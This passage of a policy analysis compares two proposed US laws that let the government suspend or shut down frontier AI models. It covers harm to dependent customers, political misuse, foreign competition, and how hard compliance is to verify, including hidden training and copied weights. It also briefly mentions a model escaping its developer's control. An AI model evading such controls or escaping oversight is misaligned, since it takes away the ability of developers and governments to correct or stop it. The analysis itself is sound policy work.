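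A mistaken order would also harm customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of businesses that depend on a model the government shuts down. A hospital that used the model to schedule operations would need a substitute within hours. Both bills partly address this by allowing narrower measures than a complete shutdown, and time limits reduce the harm from a mistake. They don't help a developer that falls permanently behind its competitors during those 45 days.

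Political misuse is harder to guard against. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at will, and could use an order to punish a critic or help an ally's company. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the federal centre that tests AI models were recently asked to report informally to the White House (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that President Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board in November to reinstate its chief executive. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* raised a similar worry, objecting to the attorney general's discretion over what counted as an "unreasonable risk" in an earlier version of that law.

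The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days and publish the final ones. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except under the bill. But the bill's protections have a gap in the first 45 days. The exception that lets courts hear constitutional claims early covers challenges to the law and to the Secretary's authority, but does not clearly cover a complaint that a particular order was an act of revenge. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a week would close this gap with little loss of safety, provided the orders stayed in force meanwhile.

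An administration can also misuse the power by never using it. An administration that opposes regulation could ignore a referral from a verification organisation, and the bill gives nobody else the authority to issue an order. This is the best argument for letting states keep their own powers, because a state attorney general can still ask a court for an injunction when the federal government refuses to act.

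### Foreign rivals and verification

One objection to suspensions is that an American order would not bind laboratories in China, which could catch up in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones. A 45-day suspension would use up more than a third of that lead, and a provisional order followed by one full final order could last 135 days, longer than the entire lead. The objection is therefore weak against a single short order but serious if orders are repeatedly renewed.

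Several things would limit the damage to America's lead over a rival country. An order can leave a company's other models alone, and other American developers would keep working. A model that escapes its developer's control is also a doubtful advantage. The government could protect the lead by other means, such as the tighter controls on chip exports that members of both parties want to attach to the annual defence bill. The suspended developer would still lose ground, first to its domestic rivals.

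How hard an order is to verify depends on what it stops. Anyone can check whether a model is still on sale. Training is easier to hide because the same chips can train models or serve customers, and a data centre's electricity use does not show which it is doing. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would check compliance through audits, remote data and on-site inspections. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verification organisations' continuous access would help at the largest developers, and the threat of prison would give employees at other developers a strong reason not to take part in secret training.

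Deletion is even harder to verify, because a copy of a model's weights fits on a few storage drives. No order can be fully effective against a model whose weights are already public. The government could stop the developer from distributing it, but thousands of people might already have copies, and most of them would be outside any court's reach.
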